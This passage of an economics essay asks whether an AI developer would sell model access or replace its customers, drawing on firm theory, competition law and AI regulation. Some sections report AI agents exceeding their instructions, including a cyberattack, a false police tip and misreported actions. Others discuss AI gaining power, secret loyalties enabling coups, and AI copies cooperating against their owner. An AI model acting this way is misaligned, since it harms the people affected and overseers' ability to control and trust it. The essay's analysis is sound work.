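A seller can also leave some of the checking to its customers. A bookkeeping firm will pay less for an AI whose work it has to check, so the developer still bears the cost indirectly. But the firm employs people who know the shops' accounts, and they might check the work for 5 per shop when it would cost the developer 15. The firm would then pay up to 45 per shop for the AI, while the developer would earn only 35 by entering the market itself.

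An AI can also fail its developer by pursuing its own aims, which is more dangerous because the developer may not notice. A company that relies widely on its AI will let it write the next model's code, run the computers that store the model and check the work of other AIs. If the AI's aims differ from the company's, each new task gives it more power. Anthropic accepts that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Selling access doesn't solve this problem, since it spreads a faulty model further. But customers give the AI separate jobs, and they can complain or stop paying when it misbehaves.

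In 2026, AI agents from both leading developers went beyond their instructions. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and that one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. A company would be rash to let an AI that oversteps its instructions run a bank, even if it isn't seeking power.

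In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and did not always report its actions accurately. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI later released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the problem only delayed the company's sales.

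OpenAI's head of safety systems said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. If the bar for internal use is lower, a developer could end up keeping the models it trusts least for its own use. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who worried that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. According to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

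A developer with poor control over its best model may therefore stop selling it, even if selling would earn more. Keeping a model in-house for this reason is weak evidence of a plan to replace customer firms. A developer that cannot trust its AI with customers would also struggle to carry out such a plan.

### The model and its methods

A developer has to protect its model's trained parameters, or weights, and its knowledge of how to train models. A thief who copies the weights can run the AI at once, given enough chips, but may not know how to improve it. Someone who learns the methods has to spend months training a model, but may then be able to build the next one.

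A rival that copied the weights and sold access would wipe out the developer's profit from bookkeeping, as any equal rival would. A foreign government that stole the weights might never sell access. The developer could then keep its profits from bookkeeping but would probably lose any decisive strategic advantage.

Refusing to sell access prevents customers from distilling the model, but it does little against thieves or dishonest employees. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with companies in China. Knowledge also spreads legally when researchers change jobs, because they remember which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, generally does not let employers forbid their staff to join a competitor.

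Kokotajlo argued in the 2019 exchange that one company can keep secrets from the rest of the economy more easily than the rest of the economy can keep secrets from it, because secrets known to many people tend to get out. The leading project could then learn from everyone else while they learned little from it. He also expected AI to speed up research much more than it would speed up spying, because spies would still need time to infiltrate an organisation. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, but still took four more years to build its own.

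Christiano doubted that the leader would have this advantage. Other companies also keep their technology private while charging people to use it, so he saw no reason why the leader should be able to spy on them when they couldn't spy on the leader. He added that a company that cuts itself off to keep out spies usually loses more in trade than it gains in protection. He also thought that spying should matter less than it does now if research speeds up more than spying does. Kokotajlo replied that it would matter more, because each stolen secret would be worth more.

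The Soviet example may be misleading for AI. Soviet engineers had to build reactors and factories before they could use what the spies had told them, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied and run. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore stronger for methods, which take time to learn and apply, than for finished models. Even for methods, the argument depends on how many people know them. If each person who knows a secret independently has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of 100 people does so is 87%. With 20 people, it is 33%.

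AI could help a company keep its secrets by doing work that would otherwise require more people to know them. An AI cannot take a job with a competitor, and the company can record everything it does and delete its memory afterwards. But the AI would have to know the secrets to do the work, so the company could be sure of keeping them only if it could control the AI.

Security also takes time. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had postponed training its next model, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, says the delay was at least six weeks and was partly to protect the weights better. It adds that only Anthropic knows the original date and that nobody outside can verify the delay. If rivals kept working at their usual pace, six weeks would use up nearly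 a quarter of a six-month lead.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check on the AI. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the evaluators have received less access in practice, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

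### The people in the company

A developer is made up of people who may want different things. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The staff could overrule the board because OpenAI was worth little without them. But the episode is poor evidence that staff would stop a profitable plan, because they were supporting their chief executive and many owned shares that his departure put at risk.

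In 2026 more of the objections were about safety. Some of the employees in Mills's report wanted their companies to stop training new models. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reported that after three safety researchers left OpenAI, some of their colleagues began to doubt the company's approach to safety. People who object can refuse to do the work, talk to journalists or leave, and those who leave may take what they know to a rival developer. But their objections would not necessarily make the developer sell its AI. The staff in Mills's report worried about releasing the strongest models, so a manager could satisfy some of them by keeping those models in-house.

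A listed developer could not stop selling its AI's labour without telling its shareholders, because it would be giving up most of its revenue. Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026. Shareholders might respond by selling their shares, voting against the directors or suing, or they might buy more shares if they thought the plan would work. Other shareholders have less influence at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.

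This check could disappear if AI replaced the staff. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make this argument about governments in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought. Seizing power illegally has so far required help from many people, including soldiers and officials, and a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their work would remove the need to persuade them.

The report describes three ways this could happen. The head of a company or government could replace people with AI that is openly loyal to him. Someone could secretly train a loyalty into an AI, which might pass it on to the models it helps to build. Or, in an extreme form of internal use, a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and develop weapons.

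The same reasoning applies to a developer's ordinary business decisions. Executives who need 1,000 researchers have to offer them a plan they can accept, but if a very capable AI meant they needed only 20, they could carry on without anyone who objected. An AI workforce might also reduce agency costs, the losses that arise because the people doing the work have different goals from the owner.

However, employees would probably have to help build the AI that replaced them, so they could still object before it was ready. They could also train it to refuse illegal orders and let outsiders test it for hidden loyalties, as the report recommends. The argument also depends on the first kind of control, because executives who replaced their staff with an AI that had its own aims would lose the people most likely to warn them about those aims.

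### Competition law

American competition law forbids a company to gain or keep monopoly power by shutting competitors out, but allows it to replace them by selling a better product. EU law has similar rules for companies that dominate a market. A developer could therefore use its AI to write better payroll software, charge less for it and bankrupt the incumbent without breaking the law. Selling below cost to drive out competitors can be illegal, but a developer whose AI works very cheaply would not need to.

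Whether a dominant developer could refuse to sell access is less clear. Companies are normally free to choose their customers, but courts have sometimes made exceptions:

| Case | What the company did | Was it illegal? |
|---|---|---|
| *Otter Tail* (US, 1973) | Refused to supply or carry electricity for towns that wanted to run their own networks | Yes |
| *Commercial Solvents* (EU, 1974) | Stopped selling an ingredient to a drug maker after deciding to make the drug itself | Yes |
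| *Berkey Photo* (US, 1979) | Launched a camera and matching film without warning competing film and camera companies in advance | No |
| *Aspen Skiing* (US, 1985) | Ended a joint ski pass with a smaller competitor and refused to sell it lift tickets even at full price | Yes |
| *Bronner* (EU, 1998) | Refused to carry a small competitor's newspaper on its home-delivery network | No |
| *Trinko* (US, 2004) | Gave competitors poor access to its telephone network | No, although telephone regulations required access |
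| *Android Auto* (EU, 2025) | Refused to make its in-car platform work with another company's app for charging electric cars | It can be |

*Commercial Solvents* is the case closest to the argument, because the supplier entered its customer's market and then cut the customer off. In *Bronner*, the EU's highest court set a strict test for such cases. A refusal is illegal only if the other company cannot do without what it asked for, the refusal would probably eliminate all competition from that company, and the supplier has no good reason for it. A customer firm that can buy similar AI from a rival developer would fail this test. The duty to sell is therefore strongest when premise 3 is true and the developer has no equal.

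In *Android Auto* the court relaxed the test for platforms that a company has built for others to use as well as itself. American judges also treat a company differently if it used to sell what it now refuses to sell. In *Trinko* the Supreme Court described *Aspen Skiing* as close to the limit of antitrust liability, and stressed that the ski company had ended an arrangement it had entered voluntarily and presumably found profitable.

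Under both systems, a developer takes a greater legal risk if it stops selling access than if it never starts. It could reduce the risk by continuing to sell its older models and keeping only new ones to itself. An American court would probably allow that, particularly if the developer had never offered the new model to anyone. The result in Europe is harder to predict. A European developer that sold access but favoured its own products could also be fined, since in 2024 the EU's highest court upheld a €2.4 billion fine against Google for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

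Courts move slowly compared with AI development. The American government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and the judge ordered remedies in September 2025. A developer with a six-month lead could win or lose its market long before such a case ended. Authorities can act faster if they fear lasting damage. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept competing chatbots off WhatsApp while it investigated.

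American regulators have investigated AI developers, but apparently not for refusing to sell. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded information from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. O'Brien (2024), in *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*, reports that the FTC wanted to know whether the big companies' investments gave them undue influence or privileged access.

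Keith reports that the FTC inquiry that became public in September 2026 is about risks to consumers, not those partnerships. In October the FTC demanded documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget adds that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. These actions could force a developer to improve its safeguards but would not obviously prevent it from competing with its customers.

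### Rules on internal use

A few laws require developers to tell the authorities about the risks of internal use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only in-house. They must also summarise their assessments of these internal risks for the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so bankrupting an industry by selling better products would not count.

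New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious safety incident. The quality of these reports depends on the developers who write them. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 alongside the policy it really uses.

The EU's AI Act mainly covers models put on the market. Its introduction says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a model that a company uses purely internally, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A developer that used a secret model to run a bookkeeping service for European shops would therefore probably be covered. It is less clear whether the duties would apply to a model used only for research, because the Act also exempts some research done before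 a model reaches the market.

None of these laws makes a developer ask permission before using its model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to go further and impose speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that he suggested developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. A 60-day wait would allow about six generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The rule would not limit how much better each model was than the last.

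Having to wait two or three months before using its newest model for research would also make selling more attractive to the developer, because that research might otherwise be worth more than customers' fees. This assumes the developer could release the model during the wait. Anthropic has said it will voluntarily wait 14 days, but Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

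By early December, Congress had passed no such law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would protect large companies with rules that smaller ones could not afford to follow. If he is right, a law that limits what the leading developer does with its AI could also make it harder for new rivals to catch up.

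Governments can also push a developer towards internal use. Citing national security, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order reduces what the developer can earn from selling access to its models but doesn't affect most of its own uses of them.

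### Taxes and state control

A government that did not want to stop the developer could take part of its profits. An ordinary profit tax would not favour selling over entering. At 20%, it would take 10 of the 50 that the developer earns per shop in the bookkeeping example, whether the developer sold AI access or entered the market itself. A 20% tax only on fees for AI access would leave the developer 40 from selling and 50 from entering. A government that wanted to tax AI companies without encouraging them to replace their customers would have to tax both sources of profit.

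A government could also own part of the developer. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump raised the possibility of the government taking stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Such stakes would spread the gains more widely, but a government that received part of a developer's profits would have less reason to protect the firms the developer was replacing.

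Others want the state to take over AI companies completely. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that a technology as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to a few rich men. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that people call for political control of every major new technology, usually in the name of safety or jobs.

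The United States has taken control of private companies before, mostly in wartime. Carvalho (2025) mentions in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that Henry Ford's car factories made bombers during the Second World War. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without Congress's approval.

Carvalho expects the American government to help the leading developers more than it hinders them, because it wants to stay ahead of China and needs economic growth to pay for pensions and healthcare. He thinks it will finance these companies, protect them from spies and perhaps restrict competition between them, since competition reduces the profits that pay for research. This would give a developer much of the control it lacked, but the government would then help decide how to use the AI.

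Altman has discussed three similar possibilities with OpenAI's staff, according to Inc. Russia: an international agency that inspects AI companies, a joint organisation that supplies models to its member countries, and a single developer whose self-improving AI makes it rich enough to deny everyone else compute. He reportedly included the last one only for completeness. It is the only one in which the developer would still decide for itself whether to sell.

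## Would the limits on firm size hold for a firm staffed by AI?

A developer that had its AI, its secrets, its staff and the government under control would still have to run every business it took over. Most owners of a valuable asset don't try to run the businesses that use it. The reader who asked Abramovitch about shopping centres also mentioned airports and railway stations, which rent space to coffee shops and newsagents instead of selling coffee and newspapers. Abramovitch replied that there are gains from specialising, and that most businesses in a shopping centre have low margins or small markets. The reader had already suggested that AI might be different, because its owner may be able to copy any skill of the firms that rent it, whereas a landlord may not be able to copy a coffee chain's skills.

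Even if the developer could copy each skill, it would have to run many unrelated businesses at once. Economists have been explaining since the 1930s why that is hard, and most of their explanations are about what people know, what they want and how much they can keep track of.

### Why firms stop growing

In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if markets are good at organising work. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree a price, write a contract and check that the supplier keeps to it. Economists now call these transaction costs. A firm avoids some of them by employing people and telling them what to do. But managing people also has costs, which rise as the firm grows because its managers have more to keep track of and make more mistakes. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) gives Coase's rule that a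 firm stops growing when organising one more task inside it would cost as much as buying that task in the market.

A small model shows how this works. Suppose a business needs 300 tasks done. If it does *n* of them itself, coordinating them costs *an*², because any task may affect any other, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. Each task it buys from outside adds transaction costs of *t*. The total is

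*an*² + *t*(300 − *n*)

which is lowest when *n* = *t*/(2*a*). If *t* is 10 and *a* is 0.05, the firm should do 100 tasks itself. The 100th task adds 9.95 to its coordination costs, just less than the 10 it would cost to buy, and the 101st would add 10.05.

| Change | *a* | *t* | Tasks done in-house | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | 10 | 100 | 2,500 |
| In-house coordination costs halve | 0.025 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
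| Transaction costs halve | 0.05 | 5 | 50 | 1,375 |
| Both halve | 0.025 | 5 | 100 | 1,250 |

When both costs halve, the business spends half as much but the firm stays the same size. For the firm to do all 300 tasks, *a* would have to fall by two-thirds while *t* stayed at 10. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which made it easier to manage a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier. The telephone made firms larger or smaller depending on which cost it reduced more.

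The square in the formula is only a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If coordination costs grew with *n* to the power of 1.5, halving *a* would make the firm four times as large instead of twice as large. If they grew in proportion to *n*, they would not limit the firm's size. The firm would do every task itself if coordinating a task cost less than buying it, and none if it cost more.

Oliver Williamson, an American economist who built on Coase's theory, asked why firms don't grow without limit. Suppose a big company buys a small one, lets it run as before, and steps in only when that would benefit the whole company. The two should then do at least as well together as they did apart. The company could repeat this until it owned every business. No company has done so, which means something must stop this from working.

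Williamson thought the trouble was with incentives. The small company's owner kept every dollar she saved, but once she becomes a salaried manager in the large firm, she keeps none of it. The firm could pay her a share of her division's profit instead, but then she might skip maintenance on machines that no longer belong to her. The firm also keeps the accounts, so it could reduce her pay by charging her division more for head-office services. Neither side can convincingly promise not to do these things, so incentives are weaker in the large firm than they were in the small one. The American telephone company ITT built a group of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s, when it bought hotels, an insurer, a car-hire firm and a bakery business. It later sold many of its businesses, and in 1995 it split the rest into three companies.

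Firms still bring work in-house when contracts give them too little protection. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that one side has to make an investment that is worth much less with any other partner. For example, a supplier that builds machinery for a single customer has reason to fear that the customer will demand a lower price once it is in place.

In a 1945 essay against central planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek gave another reason for leaving decisions to separate owners. He argued that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as a ship about to sail half empty, an idle machine, or a customer's habits. The person on the spot often cannot put this knowledge into words, but can act on it before a report would reach anyone else. A company that ran a dozen industries from one head office would face the same difficulty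 as a planned economy.

### One giant firm or many services?

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson recalls that Marx and Engels predicted a monopolist in every industry, followed by mergers until a few firms ran the whole economy. He says most scholars today doubt that firms would grow so large, even without regulation. A firm does better to make something itself if it has to fit closely with the firm's main decisions or is hard to describe in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson also attributes some of the size of technology companies to policy, including the fixed costs of complying with regulation and taxes that apply to trade between firms but not within them.

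Hanson was commenting on *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to take the form of many specialised services, including services that develop new ones. His main reason is the division of labour. Knowing organic chemistry is little help with customer relations, so different people learn the two at the same time, and Drexler thinks the same will be true of machines. He points out that even a single AI system may divide its work. In one translation system from 2017, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them.

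Specialised services would not necessarily keep firms small, since one company could own all of them. Drexler largely separates the division of tasks among AI systems from the centralisation of the organisations that own them. He also accepts that if progress sped up sharply and depended on private tools, wide gaps could open between competitors, and a single leader could hold the strongest AI. Drexler's report therefore gives more support to Hanson's view of how AI will be built than to Hanson's view of how large firms will be.

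Drexler also wrote when developers usually trained a separate model for each task. They now train one general model at great expense and adapt it cheaply to many uses. Suppose training a model from scratch for one job costs $10 billion, while a general model costs $9.9 billion plus $0.1 billion for each job. The two methods cost the same for one job, but for ten jobs separate models cost $100 billion and the general model costs $10.9 billion. Developers still have some reason to make specialised versions, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

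A market like this can have a few companies that make general models and many that supply services built on them. Concentration among the model makers would then be weak evidence of concentration among bookkeepers or law firms. But general models weaken the argument from the division of labour. In the example, a developer that already serves nine industries can train its AI for a tenth industry at a hundredth of the cost of starting again.

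Hanson quotes several critics of Drexler's report who expected something like this. One wrote that if many services need similar abilities, combining them in a single AI would probably be more efficient. Hanson replied that people have always underestimated how hard it is to build huge firms and huge pieces of unstructured software. The critics have been closer to the truth about software so far, because a single model now does work that once needed dozens of separate programs. The record on firms still favours Hanson, but it covers only large firms staffed by people.

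### Would copies of one AI work together better than people?

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argued that a firm staffed by AI could grow far larger than any firm today. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do almost any job a person can.) Many industries already favour large firms, because of fixed costs and because some products are worth more when more people use them. These firms stop growing because the cost of coordinating their employees rises faster than their size. If copies of one AI did all the work and all served the same person, the firm would have no agency costs, because no worker would have aims of its own.

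Agency costs include much more than laziness and theft. For example, a company can lose out when its managers mislead each other. Suppose its repair division can do a job for 30, and its hotel division would gain 50 from having it done. If each manager's bonus depends on their own division's profit, the repair manager may claim the job costs 45, and the hotel manager may claim it is worth only 35. The job then doesn't get done, and the company misses a gain of 20. Two copies of an AI that both wanted the company to do well would report 30 and 50. Dai thinks this honesty is a large part of the advantage, because people with different aims often cannot rely on each other to tell the truth.

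Bostrom had already suggested in *Superintelligence* that a project run by AI might escape the management problems of human organisations, also because the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, had considered the same possibility for emulations, which are computer copies of human brains. A company could copy one loyal person thousands of times, but that person would not be the best at every job. If it copied the best person for each job, its workers would again differ in their values. Dai thinks AI would largely escape this trade-off, because copies could learn different jobs and keep the same aims.

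All of this assumes that the copies share the owner's aims, which developers cannot yet guarantee. Copies that shared some other aim might cooperate just as well against the owner.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, summarising Dai's post for his newsletter, found the argument compelling for human-level AI that does what its owner intends. But he doubted that agency costs were the whole problem. When he worked in large companies, his aims didn't conflict with the company's, but its plan, in so far as it had one, was too large and complicated for him to understand. Copies of an AI would also have to tell each other what they had learned. If 10,000 copies each wrote a page a day and read all the others' pages, together they would read about 100 million pages a day. If they sent their pages to one coordinator instead, it would have to read 10,000 pages a day and decide what each copy needed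 to know.

AI systems might be able to avoid some of this communication by merging. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* observes that people rely on markets and institutions partly because they cannot merge into one larger person, whereas AI models perhaps could. This is speculative, and a merged AI would still have to move information within itself. *Alignment as Institutional Design* applies Coase's rule to this problem. Splitting an AI into more parts that compete for resources reveals more about what each part is worth, but measuring and comparing the parts takes computation. Beyond some number of parts, the extra computation outweighs the value of the information.

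Shah also thought that Dai's argument might not apply to Drexler's specialised services, because AI systems trained for different tasks could develop conflicting goals. A sales service trained to win contracts might promise customers things the support service could not deliver. Dai agreed, and concluded that competition would push companies away from specialised services and towards copies of a single general AI.

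Dai replied to the point about communication with Hanson's idea that a firm could let each division work almost like a separate company, with a chief executive who looks for "rare chances to gain value by coordinating division activities". In the small model, coordinating 300 tasks in an undivided firm costs 4,500. Splitting them among three divisions of 100 tasks costs 500 per division, or 1,500 in total, so the firm saves money if dealings between its divisions cost less than 3,000.

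Hanson's firm of divisions closely resembles the arrangement Williamson thought people could not sustain. Williamson's reasons apply poorly to AI managers that share the owner's aims. A manager that wants no bonus has no reason to neglect the machines, and the company has no reason to cheat it. The company could take over one business after another and leave each to run much as before, so it would not need one enormous mind to plan everything. This is the most convincing part of Dai's case. The developer would still have to supply each business's complementary assets and deal with any human staff who remained.

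Shah also worried that a single company might lose the information that comes from firms failing. Independent firms that do a job badly lose money and close, which shows everyone else what not to do, whereas divisions of one company survive or fail together. Shah guessed that little information would be lost. Dai answered that the company could keep separate accounts for each division and close those that lost money, although it might be hard to judge how much a loss-making division helped the others. Shah accepted this, but had been imagining divisions with a monopoly in their own fields, where the company would have no alternative if a division performed badly.

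The loss could be larger than Shah guessed if copies of one AI ran all the divisions. Suppose 100 independent shopkeepers each have a 10% chance of misjudging a new product. About ten will get it wrong, and they can see their mistake from the other 90 shops. One hundred copies with the same information would probably all be right or all be wrong. Head office could tell them to try different things, but it would have to choose what to vary and rely on the same AI to interpret the results.

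By the end of the exchange, Shah was more convinced that agency problems were the main limit on firm size. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had told him, without explaining why, that people with exactly the same values could still coordinate badly. They also disagreed about whether governments would allow such a company to form. Dai read American merger law as forbidding mergers that reduce competition, and a merger between two monopolies in different industries would not obviously do that. Shah expected the authorities to stop such mergers anyway. Dai thought governments might eventually come under pressure to allow them, since a country that limited the size of its AI-run companies could fall behind one that did not.

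### Can head office know enough?

Shared aims would not give head office the local knowledge that Hayek described. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI will make much of that knowledge available to it, and that firms will therefore grow.

A chain of cafés illustrates their model. A café's manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and head office into coordinating the cafés. No contract can specify all this effort in advance, so each side's effort depends partly on what it could earn if the two fell out. A manager who owns her café could still earn money from her knowledge without the chain. She makes less effort to learn if the chain owns the café, because her knowledge would then earn her nothing after a split.

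Two numbers decide which arrangement is better. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable effort becomes when head office directs the cafés together. The other, α, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the value of her effort a manager could get without head office. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, joint direction has to raise the value of effort by more than 60%. The result changes if head office cannot obtain what the managers know, because a café is then useless to head office without its manager. Head office's ownership of the cafés would weaken the managers' incentives without improving its own, so the managers should own the cafés, as Hayek would have expected.

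AI changes this in two ways. It turns local knowledge into something the company can store and own, for instance by learning a neighbourhood's tastes from sales records or an expert's methods from transcripts of her work. It also lets head office keep track of more cafés at once. If there are *N* cafés and head office can handle only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

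With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, joint direction has to multiply the value of effort by about 2.5 if head office can handle five, but only about 1.24 if it can handle all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers.

The model's case for local ownership depends on managers making less effort when they have less to gain. An AI manager might learn the neighbourhood's tastes whoever owned the café, so the model may understate the advantage of central ownership for a firm staffed entirely by AI. That advantage still depends on how much the businesses have in common. Joint direction helps two cafés that share suppliers, recipes and a brand, but it would do much less for a café and a bank, so λ would be close to 1 and central ownership would bring little. The model therefore explains why one company might own most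 of the cafés better than it explains why a developer would own cafés, banks and hospitals.

The evidence Brynjolfsson and Hitzig collect also comes mostly from growth within an industry. In the 1980s the American biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at head office to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided which goods each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the top four firms' share of their industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and several studies link this rise to spending on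 information technology.

These changes came from ordinary computers and software, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that past trends may not show what more powerful AI will do. Walmart's case also supports the opposite argument. By 1991 it had a system that helped head office restock the shops and shared live sales data with suppliers. This made it easier both to manage shops and to deal with manufacturers. Walmart became an enormous retailer mainly by running more shops, and it went on buying most of what it sold from other companies.

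Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why firms might not centralise. Some knowledge is hard to write down, and AI systems do worse than people in rare situations for which they have little data. The law may still require a human doctor or pilot, and people may want a human judge or therapist even where the law doesn't require one. Instructions from a distant computer can arrive too late. They expect most of these obstacles to matter less as AI improves. However, they suggest that local decisions may work better in periods of upheaval, when reacting quickly to local news is especially valuable. A developer that replaced whole industries would cause such upheaval.

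### Dealing with other firms gets cheaper too

If AI reduces the costs that keep firms small, it may also reduce the costs that make firms necessary. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could very cheaply learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them. An agent could ask a hundred suppliers for quotes at once and bargain with several of them for months, because the only cost would be computing. Once agents do this well, firms will reconsider what they make themselves and what they buy.

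Some transaction costs could rise. If AI lets people write tailored job applications with almost no effort, employers will have to sort through many more of them. Sellers who face well-informed agents may find new ways to hide the true price. Companies will also have to establish whom an agent represents before they trust it. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether companies that sell AI agents will need to build their own models, but expect that if so, the market for agents will become about as concentrated as the market for models.

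Klein and Wieczorek (2026) go further in *The Headless Firm* and predict that firms in some industries will break up into small specialists. They argue that in the past, the cost of making separate suppliers' systems work together could grow with the square of the number of suppliers, because each pair might need its own connection. Fifty suppliers form 1,225 pairs. With a common standard, each supplier connects once, so 50 connections are enough. Klein and Wieczorek disclose that they founded a company that builds tools for this kind of business.

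Their prediction requires the cost of checking a job to grow more slowly than the number of suppliers involved. That is plausible when the customer can reuse the same tests, but less so when the suppliers' work interacts, because someone then has to find out whose mistake caused a failure. Klein and Wieczorek expect specialists to do best where knowledge changes quickly, customers can easily switch systems and suppliers can agree on standards. They think industries that need a lot of capital, or whose knowledge is stable, may become more concentrated.

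Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use almost the same arithmetic to argue for larger firms. Like a common standard, a head office acts as a hub, so it needs only 50 links to deal with 50 branches. The smaller number of links therefore does not by itself favour either arrangement. A head office can order its branches to cooperate, but a firm that buys through a standard can quickly drop a bad supplier. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) suggests that the result will depend partly on a country's institutions, since the same technology could spread its benefits widely or enrich whoever controls the standard.

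Klein and Wieczorek have another argument for specialists, based on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. A bookkeeping specialist can study a new tax law once and spread the cost over many clients, whereas a firm that does its own books has to bear the whole cost. This is a good reason for an ordinary firm to buy bookkeeping, but a weaker reason for a developer to stay out of the business, because a developer with 1,000 bookkeeping branches could also study the law once and use what it learned in all of them.

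The need to hold someone responsible for mistakes is a reason to keep work in-house. *Redrawing the AI Map* points out that a company which uses an AI's output may have to defend it to a customer, a regulator or a court. If three suppliers' agents each produced part of a faulty set of accounts, it may be unclear who can explain the error or who should pay for it. Making suppliers easier to find and bargain with would not remove that problem. If a single firm did all the work, the customer would at least know which firm was responsible.

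But a firm may find many agents hard to coordinate, even if it owns all of them. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a *California Management Review* article warning that companies can mistake a growing number of agents for greater efficiency, while the agents fail to work together. The article concludes that AI will change the boundaries of firms but not remove the need for firms.

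### Which cost has to fall faster?

A developer could replace firms across the economy only if the cost of coordinating work inside it fell much faster than the cost of dealing with other firms. In the small model, for a firm to grow from 100 tasks to 10,000, *a* would have to fall a hundredfold relative to *t*. If AI made both costs a hundred times lower, the firm would still do 100 tasks.

Much of what AI does cheaply, such as reading, writing, calculating and keeping records, reduces both costs. Conflicts of interest are different, because copies of an AI inside one firm would have no reason to bluff each other if they shared the firm's aims, while AI agents bargaining for different owners would have as much reason to bluff as the owners do, and better agents might bluff more skilfully. Dai's argument is therefore the best reason to expect *a* to fall faster than *t*. It also makes the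 size of the firm depend on premise 2, because a developer that had to watch its AI closely would be paying agency costs again.

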